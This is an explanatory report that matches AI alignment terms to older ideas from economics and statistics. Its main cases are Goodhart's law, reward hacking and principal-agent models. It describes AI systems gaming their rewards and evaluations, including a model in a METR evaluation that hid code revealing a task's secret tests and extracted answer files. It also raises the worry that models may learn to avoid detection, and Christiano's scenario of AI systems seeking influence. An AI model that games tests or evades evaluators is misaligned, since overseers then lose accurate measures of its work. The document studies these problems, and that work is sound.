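# Old ideas under new names in AI alignment: what was reinvented, what it cost and what was new

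## What it means to reinvent an idea

AI alignment researchers try to make artificial-intelligence systems pursue what their designers or users intend. Some of the research is practical, such as training a chatbot to refuse help with a crime but still help with homework. Some is theoretical, such as asking whether a very capable system would resist being switched off. The field is young, and many of its early writers came from outside universities. Economists, control engineers, philosophers and statisticians had worked on related problems for decades, but the newcomers were not required to read that work.

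Where alignment researchers publish matters here, because much of their work appears on web forums, where posts need no bibliography and no editor asks for one. The main forums are LessWrong, the Alignment Forum that grew out of it, and the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to use evidence and calculation to do good. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind issue their own reports, and papers go onto arXiv, an open preprint server, often before peer review. Asterisk's *rat traps* describes LessWrong as the "de facto common room" of the rationalists, the community that formed around the site, and remarks on their fondness for epigrammatic laws and twists on existing concepts. One of its two examples, Goodhart's law, comes from an economist, and the other, "Pascal's mugging", reworks Pascal's wager.

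### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

Many alignment arguments use the language of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error. Time runs in steps. At each step *t* the system observes the state of its surroundings, *s*ₜ, takes an action, *a*ₜ, and receives a number, the reward *r*ₜ; the surroundings then pass into a new state. The system's policy is the rule by which it chooses, usually written π(*a* | *s*), the probability of taking action *a* in state *s*. The reward function, *R*(*s*, *a*), fixes which number follows which action in which state. Training adjusts the policy so as to raise the expected total

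E[*r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …],

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose a warehouse robot gains one point for every parcel it puts in the right bin and loses a hundredth of a point for every second that passes. If throwing a parcel takes less time than carrying it, training will favour throwing, because the score doesn't include damage to the contents. The reward function is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the warehouse owner wants. With language models, the reward function is often itself a trained network. People compare pairs of answers, and engineers train a network to predict which answer people will prefer, then train the language model to score well on those predictions. The score is therefore a proxy for human judgment, which is itself an imperfect guide to what is good.

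### Four relations between a new term and an old one

In this report, a coinage is a new term that alignment writers have introduced, whether or not the idea behind it is new. If an older field already had the idea, or something like it, the coinage may be a reinvention, a rebranding, a partial overlap or a borrowing with credit. Luke Muehlhauser gave examples of all four when he matched the "Sequences", the long series of Eliezer Yudkowsky's essays that LessWrong grew out of, to academic work. He was not a hostile critic, since he was then running the Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky had co-founded.

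To reinvent an idea is to arrive at it without knowing that it is already in the literature. Muehlhauser (2012), in *Eliezer's Sequences and Mainstream Academia*, gave Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory as an example. The theory concerns choices that somebody else may already have predicted, and the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn had published something close to it some years earlier. Both drew a causal graph of the problem, added a node for the deterministic process by which the chooser decides, and had the chooser maximise expected utility over the values of that node. Spohn called it an intention node and Yudkowsky a logical node. Muehlhauser wrote that he did not think Yudkowsky had come across Spohn's work. His caution is appropriate, because there is seldom a record of what a writer has or hasn't read.

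Rebranding means giving a new name to an idea whose earlier source the writer knows. The worked case below, "conservation of expected evidence", is an example. In a partial overlap, the two terms share some content, and each has some that the other lacks. Muehlhauser's example is Yudkowsky's theory of what moral words mean, which has much in common with the theories of Frank Jackson and Peter Railton and, Muehlhauser added, must face some of the same criticisms. Reinvention and rebranding differ in what the writer knew, not in how much the content overlaps, so a new term can easily be a reinvention in one part and new in another.

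Almost nobody minds when an idea is borrowed with credit. Yudkowsky described one of his essays on truth as Tarskian, after the logician Alfred Tarski, so readers can find the original. Credit does not always prevent duplicated work, though. In a 2024 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, Henry Howard complained that a popular post on economic growth in poor countries reinvented development economics. Erich Grunewald replied that the post mentioned development economics eleven times. Howard answered that it also proposed four person-years of careful analysis, which development economists already do.

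Loose precedents are easy to find. Yudkowsky objected in the comments that Muehlhauser's list greatly overstated the resemblance, because philosophy is so varied that someone has held a view similar to almost any idea. He said Leibniz's monads anticipate timeless quantum mechanics to about the same degree, which is hardly at all. Muehlhauser had called his list preliminary, and he added a note that most of the Sequences' content was probably original. Yudkowsky's objection is a fair warning, but it has less force against a match like Spohn's, where the two theories agree node by node.

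Psychologists have had names for two confusions about terms for about a century. The jingle fallacy is assuming that two different things are the same because they share a name, and the jangle fallacy is assuming that one thing is two because it has two names. According to Wikipedia, Edward Thorndike introduced the first term in 1904, and Truman Kelley coined the second in 1927 after observing that educational testers treated "achievement" and "intelligence" as distinct although the measurements largely coincided. The psychologist Jack Block was still complaining about both fallacies in 1995, in a passage that Improbable Research's *Science fallacies in the Jingle Jangle Jungle* (2020) reprints. He wrote that the jingle fallacy suggests agreements that do not exist and that the jangle fallacy produces useless redundancy, sometimes because people don't know the history.

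Reinvention and rebranding both invite the jangle fallacy, the assumption that two things differ because their names do. The jingle fallacy, the assumption that two things are the same because they share a name, is just as easy to commit. Textbooks on reinforcement learning call the learning system an "agent", meaning only that it acts. In economics, an agent carries out a task for someone else, the principal, and may have its own reasons for doing the task badly. A reader who slides from the first sense to the second assumes a conflict of interest without arguing for it.

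### A worked case: conservation of expected evidence

A doctor thinks it 30% likely that a patient has a certain illness, and she orders a test. There is a 40% chance that the test will come back positive, which would raise her probability to 60%, and a 60% chance that it will come back negative, which would lower it to 10%. Before she opens the envelope, the average of the probabilities she may end up with is

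0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 10% = 24% + 6% = 30%,

which is where she began. Counting heads gives the same answer. Of 100 such patients, 40 test positive and 24 of those are ill, while 60 test negative and 6 of those are ill, so 30 are ill in all. Nor could she alter one figure and leave the others alone. If a positive result, still with a 40% chance, were to take her to 70%, a negative one would have to take her down to about 3%.

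The doctor's probability is more likely to fall than to rise, so it is wrong to sum this up, as people sometimes do, by saying that one cannot predict which way one's beliefs will move. The expected change is still zero, because a 40% chance of gaining 30 points adds 12 points on average and a 60% chance of losing 20 points subtracts 12.

Yudkowsky gave the principle its LessWrong name in a 2007 blog post, *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. His example came from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and in 1631 published an attack on how courts convicted them. The courts treated an evil life as proof of guilt, and a good life too, on the grounds that witches take care to appear virtuous. They also counted both fear and calm in prison against the accused. Yudkowsky argued that such reasoning, besides being unfair, breaks the rules of probability. If both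 possible observations raised the probability of guilt, the average probability afterwards would be higher than the probability beforehand, but the two must be equal. A good life can be evidence of witchcraft only if a bad life is evidence against it.

Probability theorists know the principle as a special case of the law of iterated expectations, E[*Y*] = E[E[*Y* | *X*]]. In words, the average of a quantity equals the average of its group averages, each weighted by the size of its group, much as the mean height in a school is the weighted mean of the heights in its classes. Let *Y* be 1 if the hypothesis *H* is true and 0 if it is false, so that its average is just the probability of *H*. Let *X* record whether the evidence *E* turns up. The law then reads

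P(*H*) = P(*H* | *E*) P(*E*) + P(*H* | not-*E*) P(not-*E*),

which is the equation in Yudkowsky's post. Textbooks also call the general law the law of total expectation, the tower rule and Adam's law, so mathematicians can hardly claim to have kept to one name themselves.

The comments under Yudkowsky's post strongly suggest that he rebranded the theorem rather than reinvented it. A reader named Barkley searched the web for the phrase, found only Yudkowsky's blog, and concluded that Yudkowsky was asserting a law nobody else knew about. Yudkowsky replied that he had coined the phrase but was certainly not the first to point out the law, and he mentioned Robin Hanson's remark that our best estimate of anything should show no predictable trend. Barkley had committed the jangle fallacy by taking an old theorem for a new one because he couldn't find it under its new name.

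The same exchange contains a jingle. Yudkowsky called the principle "normative", meaning that it prescribes how a correct reasoner's beliefs should behave. Barkley thought the word referred to values and could not see how they were relevant. Another commenter said that researchers on cognitive bias use the word in a sense few other fields share.

Barkley also had a more substantial objection. He said that the equation holds at one moment and doesn't cover what happens when news arrives. His example was that before anybody saw a black swan, people were nearly certain that all swans were white, and then one sighting wiped out the belief. Yudkowsky answered that the conditional probability a person holds today should be the belief she adopts tomorrow if the evidence comes in. He added that the near-certainty of seeing another white swan, which adds a little support, should balance the remote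 chance of seeing a black one, which destroys the belief. His answer is right, but it goes beyond the equation, which follows from the axioms of probability alone. A claim about a person's future beliefs also needs the rule that she updates by conditioning on what she learns.

The case came up again seventeen years later, in the discussion where Howard and Grunewald had disagreed about development economics. Arepo (2024), in *What wheels do EAs and rationalists reinvent?*, had asked readers to match the community's concepts to academic ones, planning to collect the results in a public spreadsheet. The entries vary a good deal in quality. Contributors paired the "telephone theorem" with the noisy-channel coding theorem of information theory, traced "moral circle" to the philosopher Peter Singer, who introduced it in 1981, and argued over whether "Moloch" is anything more than a coordination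 failure. They found no counterpart for "scout mindset".

Karthik Tadepalli listed conservation of expected evidence as a restatement of the law of iterated expectations, and objected that neither the post nor its comments acknowledged the law. Ben Millwood had already used the same example to distinguish renaming an idea from reinventing it. If a concept came into the community from the academic literature, he wrote, "at worst it's rebranding the wheel". He was sure that nobody on LessWrong had rediscovered the theorem from first principles, but he granted that new names can create barriers of jargon. Millwood's account of the history is the better one. Tadepalli is right that the old name was missing, though Yudkowsky did say the discovery wasn't his. LessWrong's readers have since added the law of total expectation and the law of iterated expectations to the site's reference entry, *Conservation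 of Expected Evidence*, as other names for the principle.

### The translation test

One way to test whether an idea is new is to restate every claim made with the new term in the older vocabulary and see what can't be restated. This is more exact than arguing about whether the term is "really new", since those arguments tend to be inconclusive. The following sections apply this translation test, which consists of three questions, to every concept they cover.

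Conservation of expected evidence covers nearly the same cases as the older law. The older law applies to any quantity with an average and the newer term only to degrees of belief, so every instance of the new is an instance of the old. For other pairs of terms, whether they cover the same cases can depend on questions that aren't about words. In Arepo's thread, Robi Rahman denied that research on human extinction repeats the work of disaster planners and insurers, because the planners and insurers had looked at nothing larger than regional catastrophes. Arepo replied that how similar the two look depends on how heavily one discounts the future and how likely a badly damaged civilisation is to recover.

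Another test is whether the old results carry over. A theorem, an estimate or a known objection that applied to the old term should also apply to the new one, and if it doesn't, the translation is wrong somewhere. This is usually the most useful test, because a precedent is worth finding for what people have already learned about it. For example, the law of iterated expectations implies that conservation of expected evidence also holds for evidence with many possible outcomes, and that one need not be a Bayesian to accept the equation. Objections carry over in the same way, as Muehlhauser noted of Yudkowsky's theory of morality.

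The remainder is whatever part of the new term's content the older vocabulary cannot express or had not established. For conservation of expected evidence, it is very small. Tadepalli pointed to macroeconomics lecture notes that already state the law in terms of beliefs, so the step from the equation to future beliefs is not part of the remainder. That leaves the witch trials example and a memorable phrase, which may be useful for teaching but are not results.

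One commenter on Muehlhauser's list agreed that Spohn's theory looks very similar to Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, but thought it lacked two ideas. Spohn had tried to show that rational players could cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. In that game, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. The commenter thought Spohn could not make his argument convincing because he did not think of a decision as the output of an algorithm, or of two players running the same algorithm as logically correlated. If that is correct, Yudkowsky reinvented the graph and added the reason for cooperating.

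The test works only if the translation is accurate. Arepo offered the sorites paradox, the old puzzle about how many grains make a heap, as the academic counterpart of Yudkowsky's "cluster of thingspace", his picture of a category as a cloud of similar things. Chris Leong objected that the two were very different and proposed Wittgenstein's family resemblances instead. Muehlhauser first wrote that timeless decision theory severs the causal links running into its special node, which is what causal decision theory does. He changed the wording after Yudkowsky explained that knowing the algorithm only screens off what lies upstream, so that the earlier causes carry no further information about the choice. A reader who trusted the first version would have confused the two theories.

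## Goodhart's law, distorted incentives and reward hacking

A proxy usually becomes less reliable once people start working to raise it. AI researchers call one form of this problem reward hacking and often explain it by citing Goodhart's law. Reward hacking is related to several older claims that are rather different from one another, whereas conservation of expected evidence had a single theorem behind it.

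### Older warnings about measures

In 1956 V. F. Ridgway published an article on the harm that performance measures do in organisations. The accounting professor James Martin summarises his examples. In one, an employment office judged its interviewers by how many interviews they held, so they hurried and few applicants got jobs. In another, investigators with a quota of eight cases a month turned to quick, easy ones as the month ended and left urgent ones waiting. Ridgway doubted that more measures would help, because each worker would then have to guess which trade-offs benefit the organisation. He also distrusted weighted averages, because one that the Air Force used had set crews against each other. Psych Safety's *Dysfunctional Consequences of Performance Measurements* highlights his most quoted point, that people take even measures meant purely for information as a definition of what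 matters in the job.

Steven Kerr first published *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* in 1975. In an updated version, Kerr (1995) wrote that most organisms find out what earns a reward and then do it, or pretend to, often neglecting everything else. Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, replied that organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once, and that a seemingly inconsistent reward scheme can be a sensible way to do so.

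Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, Charles Goodhart warned that any regularity observed in statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". For example, a central bank may notice that the money supply and spending move together, and try to steer spending by restricting the money supply. Lenders and borrowers then find other channels, and spending and the money supply stop moving together. The broader slogan "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure" came later, and Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, trace it to a 1996 essay by Keith Hoskin. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas made a related argument about econometric models. The relations economists estimate from past data depend on what people expected the government to do, so a new policy can change the relations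 its designers relied on.

The psychologist Donald Campbell had presented his version in Hungary in 1974, and it appeared in Campbell (1976), *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*. He claimed that the more officials use a social indicator to make decisions, the more people will corrupt it and the more it will distort the process it is meant to monitor. Campbell's claim goes further than Goodhart's because it includes harm to the schools or police forces being measured, as well as the loss of a useful statistic.

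### Effort moves to what is measured

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) built an economic model of the managers' complaint in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. In it, a principal pays an agent a wage plus a bonus on whatever she can measure, and the agent divides effort among several tasks. Their leading example was the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Tests measure basic skills fairly well but hardly measure curiosity or creative thinking. A bonus on scores gives teachers a reason to work harder, but they give up some of that bonus for every hour they spend encouraging curiosity.

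Suppose the school can measure only basic skills. In the model, the best bonus rate is

α₁ = (B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)).

B₁ and B₂ are the value to the school of a little more effort on basic skills and on higher skills. C₁₁ and C₂₂ describe how quickly each kind of effort becomes more burdensome as the teacher does more of it, and C₁₂ describes how much more burdensome effort on one makes effort on the other. The term r is the teacher's dislike of risk, and σ² is the noise in the test scores. If effort on one doesn't affect the burden of the other, C₁₂ is zero and higher skills drop out of the formula. If the two compete for her energy, C₁₂ is positive and the bonus should shrink. For example, if B₁ equals B₂ and C₁₂ is half of C₂₂, the numerator falls by half. If teaching one makes it easier to teach the other, C₁₂ is negative and the school should pay a larger bonus.

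In some cases the best bonus is zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom imagined a building contractor whose work is worthless to the homeowner unless he gives some attention to things she can't measure, such as detail and helpful advice. They proved that although she can measure whether he finishes on time, she should pay a fixed price with no bonus for speed, even if he doesn't mind risk. They assumed that he takes some pleasure in his work, so that he does a reasonable amount without a bonus and is willing to divide it as she asks. George Baker's 1992 model, which Holmstrom and Milgrom already discussed, also implies weaker incentives. In it, the agent's actions affect the measure and the principal's profit differently, so the agent works hardest on whatever raises the measure most.

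### Reward hacking as a multitask problem

Reward hacking means getting a high score from a reward function without doing what its designer wanted. Gao and colleagues use "specification gaming" as a synonym. One of their examples is a robotic hand, trained on human feedback, that learned to look as though it was grasping a ball. The hand raised its score by looking successful to the judges without doing the task, much as a teacher might raise students' scores by drilling for the test instead of teaching the subject.

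Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, a preprint, put the AI system in the agent's place. Its work has N qualities, of which the evaluation scores only K. The system has a fixed budget of effort, and quality *i* rises with the effort *e*ᵢ it receives, at a diminishing rate. The designer's true weight on the quality is *w*ᵢ, and a scored quality also has a reward weight, *r*ᵢ. The system behaves as if it gave each quality this weight:

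- scored: λ*r*ᵢ + (1 − λ)*w*ᵢ
- unscored: (1 − λ)*w*ᵢ

Here λ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the system is driven by the score rather than by the designer's real aims, which it has partly absorbed.

Suppose a report has two qualities, readability and accuracy, each with a true weight of 1. The level of each is the square root of the effort spent on it, and total effort is 1. Only readability is scored, with a reward weight of 1. At λ = 0.5 the system's weights are 1 and 0.5, so it maximises √*e*₁ + 0.5√*e*₂. This is largest when √*e*₁ = 2√*e*₂, so readability gets four times as much effort as accuracy, 0.8 against 0.2. The true value is then √0.8 + √0.2, or 1.342, whereas an even split would give 1.414. At λ = 0.9 the weights are 1 and 0.1, accuracy gets about a hundredth of the effort, and the true value falls to about 1.09. The reward weight on readability is correct in both cases,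 so the whole loss comes from leaving accuracy out of the reward.

Wang and Huang prove that some loss of this kind occurs whenever λ is above zero and the score omits at least one quality. They conclude that reward hacking is structural and that no alignment method removes it. Their proof of the basic loss is sound, but the word "inevitable" overstates the result. At λ = 0.1 the loss in the example is about a seventh of one per cent, which few designers would notice. Holmstrom and Milgrom's homeowner avoided distortion by removing the incentive, and a designer can do the equivalent by bringing λ towards zero. Wang and Huang also concede that the loss shrinks when effort on a scored quality improves an unscored one.

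Their model also assumes, generously, that whatever part of the AI system's behaviour the score doesn't control follows the designer's true weights exactly. Holmstrom and Milgrom needed a similar assumption about the contractor's pleasure in his work, but people's professional pride gives that assumption at least some support. A language model's absorbed aims come from earlier training, much of which also used proxies. Without those aims, accuracy in the example would get no effort and the true value would be 1.

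In Wang and Huang's model, the designer's true objective is a single number, the weighted sum of the qualities, so a system that maximised a score equal to that sum would divide its effort perfectly. They are therefore mistaken in their reply to the objection that one reward model could judge a whole piece of work at once. They say that a single score is only one dimension of feedback, so it leaves the system uncontrolled in every other direction. But effort is misdirected when the score omits some qualities or weights them wrongly, however many numbers the evaluator reports.

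Wang and Huang also claim that hacking grows without bound as a system gains tools. Each pair of tools can interact, so the number of qualities to check rises roughly with the square of the number of tools. Spending on evaluation rises more slowly, so the share of qualities that are scored falls towards zero. They infer from their basic theorem that the distortion therefore grows, but the theorem proves only that there is a loss and doesn't give its size. The loss can shrink. With 100 equally important qualities, one of them scored, and λ still at 0.5, the formula gives a loss of about 0.5%, against 5% with two qualities, because the system puts too much effort into the scored quality but divides the rest correctly among the other 99. Assuming that λ or the reward weight grows with the number of tools could restore the conclusion, but Wang and Huang don't assume this.

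The new practical tool in the preprint is a "distortion index", the ratio of the system's weight on a quality to the designer's. Wang and Huang point out that engineers can often differentiate a reward model and compute its sensitivity, whereas an employer can't look inside a human performance measure. Their proof supports the rule that the quality with the lowest index gets too little effort and the one with the highest gets too much. They also make the stronger claim that a scored quality with an index below 1 gets too little, which is false in their own model. If the reward weight on readability in the example falls from 1 to 0.8, its index is 0.9, yet it still gets 76% of the effort when it deserves half. Computing the index is also harder than it sounds. A reward model takes text as input, so somebody has to measure accuracy separately before calculating how the reward responds to it.

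Wang and Huang credit Holmstrom and Milgrom for the central result, so they borrowed it rather than reinvented it. They report no experiments, but they propose one that would give the same model more tools and test whether its unscored qualities get worse.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Wang and Huang's system takes its measure as given and misallocates its effort. Proxies can fail in other ways, and alignment writers usually classify these failures with a scheme that Scott Garrabrant proposed in a forum post. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) expanded the scheme in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. They define a Goodhart effect as a collapse, caused by optimisation, in the statistical relation between a goal and its proxy.

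In the regressional variant, the proxy is the goal plus random error. Choosing the highest score selects partly for merit and partly for luck, so the winner's merit tends to be less than the score suggests. If merit and error are independent, follow bell curves and vary equally, a candidate who scores two points above average will be, on average, only one point above average in merit. Statisticians have known about this effect, called regression to the mean, since the nineteenth century. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems in the theory of agents, gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone.

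Decision analysts have their own version of this problem, which James Smith and Robert Winkler named the optimizer's curse in 2006. Suppose three projects are all truly worth zero, and an analyst's estimate of each has an unbiased error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates will average about 0.85, so the chosen project will disappoint by that much on average. Smith and Winkler proposed Bayesian adjustment as a remedy. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"*, replaced some faulty simulation results. The corrected results still showed less disappointment when the options' true values were further apart. Andrew Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, recalled publishing an overlapping analysis, "Evaluation of multilevel decision trees", a year after Smith and Winkler's. It was cited three times in twenty years, and he wondered whether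 the dry title was to blame.

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a post from the alignment community, fairly objects that regression doesn't seem to be what the original law was about, and Manheim and Garrabrant admit that their categories don't match the original discussions. How harmful regression is depends on how the errors are distributed. With bell-curve errors, it looks milder than the other failures, because a higher score still means higher merit on average. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, kept the same simple equation and changed the distribution of the error. When extreme errors are much more common than extreme merit, the proxy and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scorers, so selecting harder makes the result worse.

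Extremal Goodhart happens when optimisation pushes a system into conditions where nobody has observed the relation between the measure and the goal. A wind gauge may read too low in winds beyond its design limit, and a curve that fits moderate winds may fit storms badly. Statisticians would call this extrapolation, and machine-learning researchers call it out-of-sample prediction.

The causal variant comes from acting on a correlation without knowing what produces it. Manheim and Garrabrant mention a builder who puts up so many windmills that they change the wind he had measured. Statistics courses teach the same lesson as the difference between correlation and causation. Lucas's argument is closely related, since the policy again changes the relation it was based on, in his case because people revise their expectations.

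Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent with its own goals. Examples include Campbell's law, the multitask model with its self-interested teacher, and the story, possibly a legend, that a reward for dead cobras in colonial India led people to breed cobras. Goodhart's banks fit at least as well here as under the causal heading. Wang and Huang conjecture that a sufficiently capable AI system would shift from dividing its effort badly under a fixed evaluation to spending effort on degrading the evaluation. They name the two regimes after Goodhart and Campbell, but don't prove that such a threshold exists. Holmstrom and Milgrom had already noted in 1991 that an agent might manipulate the performance measure, and that the best contract would weigh the waste from manipulation against the benefit of real work.

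Every variant therefore has an older counterpart, and the remedies carry over: shrinking noisy estimates, distrusting extrapolation, checking what causes what, and expecting people to respond to incentives. Manheim and Garrabrant's contribution was to separate failures that writers had grouped under one name. The distinction matters in practice because a remedy for noise does not stop people from breeding cobras to collect a bounty.

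### What the AI case adds

Economists can seldom write down a principal's true objective, and they can't test the same worker under a thousand versions of a contract. Reinforcement learning researchers can do both in small or artificial settings, and most of what is new in their work comes from that.

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. They call a proxy unhackable if raising the expected proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward, and they showed that leaving a few details out of the true reward rarely produces such a proxy. A policy's expected reward is the sum, over all states and actions, of how often the policy visits each one times the reward there. Two reward functions are therefore two directions in the space of visit frequencies, and unless the directions coincide, some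 change of policy raises one expected reward and lowers the other. If a system may choose any policy, including random mixtures, only trivial proxies are unhackable, such as one that is constant or one that ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does. Nontrivial unhackable proxies do exist if the system chooses among finitely many policies.

This result covers every possible change of policy, including changes that no training process would make. Laidlaw and colleagues (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, therefore proposed defining reward hacking relative to a starting policy. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under that policy, and hacking occurs if maximising the proxy yields less true reward than the starting policy did. Their traffic example uses average speed as a proxy for short commutes. The two are correlated among ordinary human drivers, but a policy trained on speed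 produced worse commutes than typical human driving. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues. The definition is also closer to Goodhart's original idea, because it starts from a correlation that held before anyone optimised the proxy.

Gao and colleagues measured the damage. Human judgments are expensive, so they let a large reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, play the part of the people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, from which they trained smaller proxy models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-*n* sampling, which means generating *n* answers and keeping the one the proxy likes most. In both cases the gold score rose at first and later fell,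 while the proxy score went on rising. Let *d* be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the system's answers have moved from those it gave at the start. The gold scores followed

best-of-*n*: R(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*)
reinforcement learning: R(*d*) = *d*(α − β log *d*),

where α and β are fitted constants. For best-of-*n*, the gold score peaks at *d* = α/2β, and optimising further does harm. Gao and colleagues had chosen the formula from runs with *n* up to 1,000, and it went on to predict the results at 60,000.

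Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimisation. Gao and colleagues attributed α mostly to regressional effects and β mostly to extremal ones, because normally distributed noise alone would never make the gold score fall. They warned that their models were too weak to show the adversarial form of Goodhart's law and that stronger models might not follow the same pattern. Their largest reservation was that the setup leaves out any gap between what human labellers choose and what people really want.

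Later work has mostly extended these findings. The same rise and fall appears when engineers train directly on people's comparisons without a separate reward model, according to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026). Gao and colleagues had calculated that retraining the reward model *k* times during a run should bring a gain proportional to log *k*, so going from two rounds to four helps only as much as going from one to two. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes a later analysis in which retraining on fresh feedback did slow the decline, with smaller gains each time. The effect of the trained model's size is less settled. Gao and colleagues found about the same overoptimisation in the two sizes they compared, but *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites a result for direct training in which a model with 6.9 billion parameters overoptimised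 less than one with 1 billion.

Outside the laboratory there is no gold model, so the people who measure a system have to decide what counts as success. In June 2026 METR, an organisation that tests AI models, published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). It was trying to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the time skilled people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected cheating more often than in any public model it had tested with the same standard setup. In one case the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the task's secret tests, and in another it extracted source code containing the expected answer. Holmstrom and Milgrom had mentioned a similar case, in which a teacher in South Carolina was caught in 1989 giving her pupils the answers to a state test.

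| How METR treated cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | none given |

METR considered none of these a robust measurement. The gap between 11 and 270 hours comes largely from a rule about what counts as solving a task, and the rule depends on the intentions of whoever wrote it. METR also thought that prompts and the exact wording of instructions could affect how often a model cheats. It was somewhat reassured that the misbehaviour was easy to see, but added that a later model with far fewer such incidents could be more worrying, because it might have learned to avoid detection.

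## Hidden action, hidden type and AI scheming

METR's last worry was that a model might look well behaved only because it had learned what evaluators can detect. Economists have studied this kind of concealment for decades. They call it moral hazard when an agent hides what it does, as when an employee works less on days the manager is away. They call it adverse selection when an agent hides something about itself before the two sides make a deal, as when a seller knows his car is faulty and the buyer doesn't.

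Adverse selection can prevent deals that would benefit both buyer and seller. Suppose half the used cars in a town are good and half are bad. Buyers would pay 8,000 for a good car and 3,000 for a bad one, but they can't tell them apart, so they offer at most the average, 5,500. Owners of good cars want 6,000 and withdraw. Buyers then realise that only bad cars remain and offer 3,000. George Akerlof made this argument in his 1970 paper on the market for "lemons". Owners of good cars can sometimes signal their cars' quality by offering a warranty, which would cost much more to offer on a bad car.

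### What hidden effort costs

Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, illustrate moral hazard with a gold mine. A successful search brings the employer 2,000 and a failed one 500. Hard work costs the worker *c* and raises the chance of success from 1/3 to 2/3, while shirking costs him nothing. The employer sees only whether he finds gold, so if she pays a flat wage, he shirks and the mine yields 1,000 on average.

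Suppose she pays him a bonus *w* if he finds gold and nothing if he doesn't. Working hard then brings him (2/3)*w* − *c* on average, and shirking brings him (1/3)*w*. He works hard if

(2/3)*w* − *c* ≥ (1/3)*w*, which means *w* ≥ 3*c*.

Rauba and colleagues set the cost of effort at 10, so a bonus of 30 is enough. They give the bonus as 100, which would fit an effort cost of about 33, and they use the same wrong bonus to calculate the employer's expected profit as about 1,433. With a bonus of 30, the mine yields 1,500 on average and the employer expects to pay out 20, so her expected profit is 1,480. The correction helps their argument, because good incentives are cheaper than they calculated.

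The worker receives 20 on average for effort that costs him 10. The other 10 is an agency rent, meaning pay beyond what the employer would need to offer if she could observe his effort. In that case she would pay 10 for hard work and keep 1,490. The rent also depends on her being unable to fine him. If she could pay him 20 for success and charge him 10 for failure, the gap would still be 30, so he would still work hard, but his average pay would fall to 10.

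Agency loss is the gap between the outcome the principal wants and the one she gets. In the example it equals the rent, but it can be much larger. Suppose hard work costs the worker 300 and raises the mine's average yield by 500, so it is worth doing. But the bonus would have to be 900, and the employer would expect to pay out 600 to gain 500. She therefore offers no bonus, and the worker shirks. He earns no rent, and the gain of 200 from hard work is lost.

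### Would cleverer agents be worse ones?

In 2019 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described two ways AI could go badly without a sudden takeover. In one, machine learning makes it much easier to pursue measurable goals, such as higher profits or fewer complaints to the police, and society drifts away from what people want. In the other, some systems come to seek influence because it helps them meet whatever standard people set. People might realise this only when many automated systems fail together.

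In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019), the economist Robin Hanson replied that such fears don't fit the large literature on agency problems. He thought it plausible that rents and losses grow roughly in proportion to the value of what agents do. On his reading, Christiano's argument required losses to grow so much faster than benefits that people end up worse off than before. Hanson listed conditions that make agency problems harder, including hidden actions, noisy outcomes, impatience and agents who can easily coordinate. He wrote that researchers had not found that smarter agents cause more trouble, and that most models already assume perfectly rational agents and still produce modest rents. As an example, he doubted that a twelve-year-old monarch would be worse off with cleverer advisers. He concluded that anyone who thinks AI is radically different should have to argue for it.

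Christiano answered in the comments that these models also assume a perfectly rational principal. He wrote that economists usually represent a difference in intelligence as a difference in information, so a principal who can't follow the agent's reasoning should face losses like those of one who can't see its evidence. He also rejected Hanson's reading of the scenario, arguing that rents would make AI systems richer and that people would lose influence over the future even if their own wealth grew, especially since property rights are not very secure. He wrote that the young monarch would get into trouble when the king next door acquired much smarter advisers, because she would have to defer more and more to her own advisers to keep up.

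Hanson was not persuaded, replying that only some kinds of information cause agency problems, such as what an agent knows about its own ability and effort, and that smarter agents would not obviously have much more of it. He said that economists had already modelled perfectly rational agents working for less rational principals without finding huge rents, and asked for a concrete model that showed the opposite.

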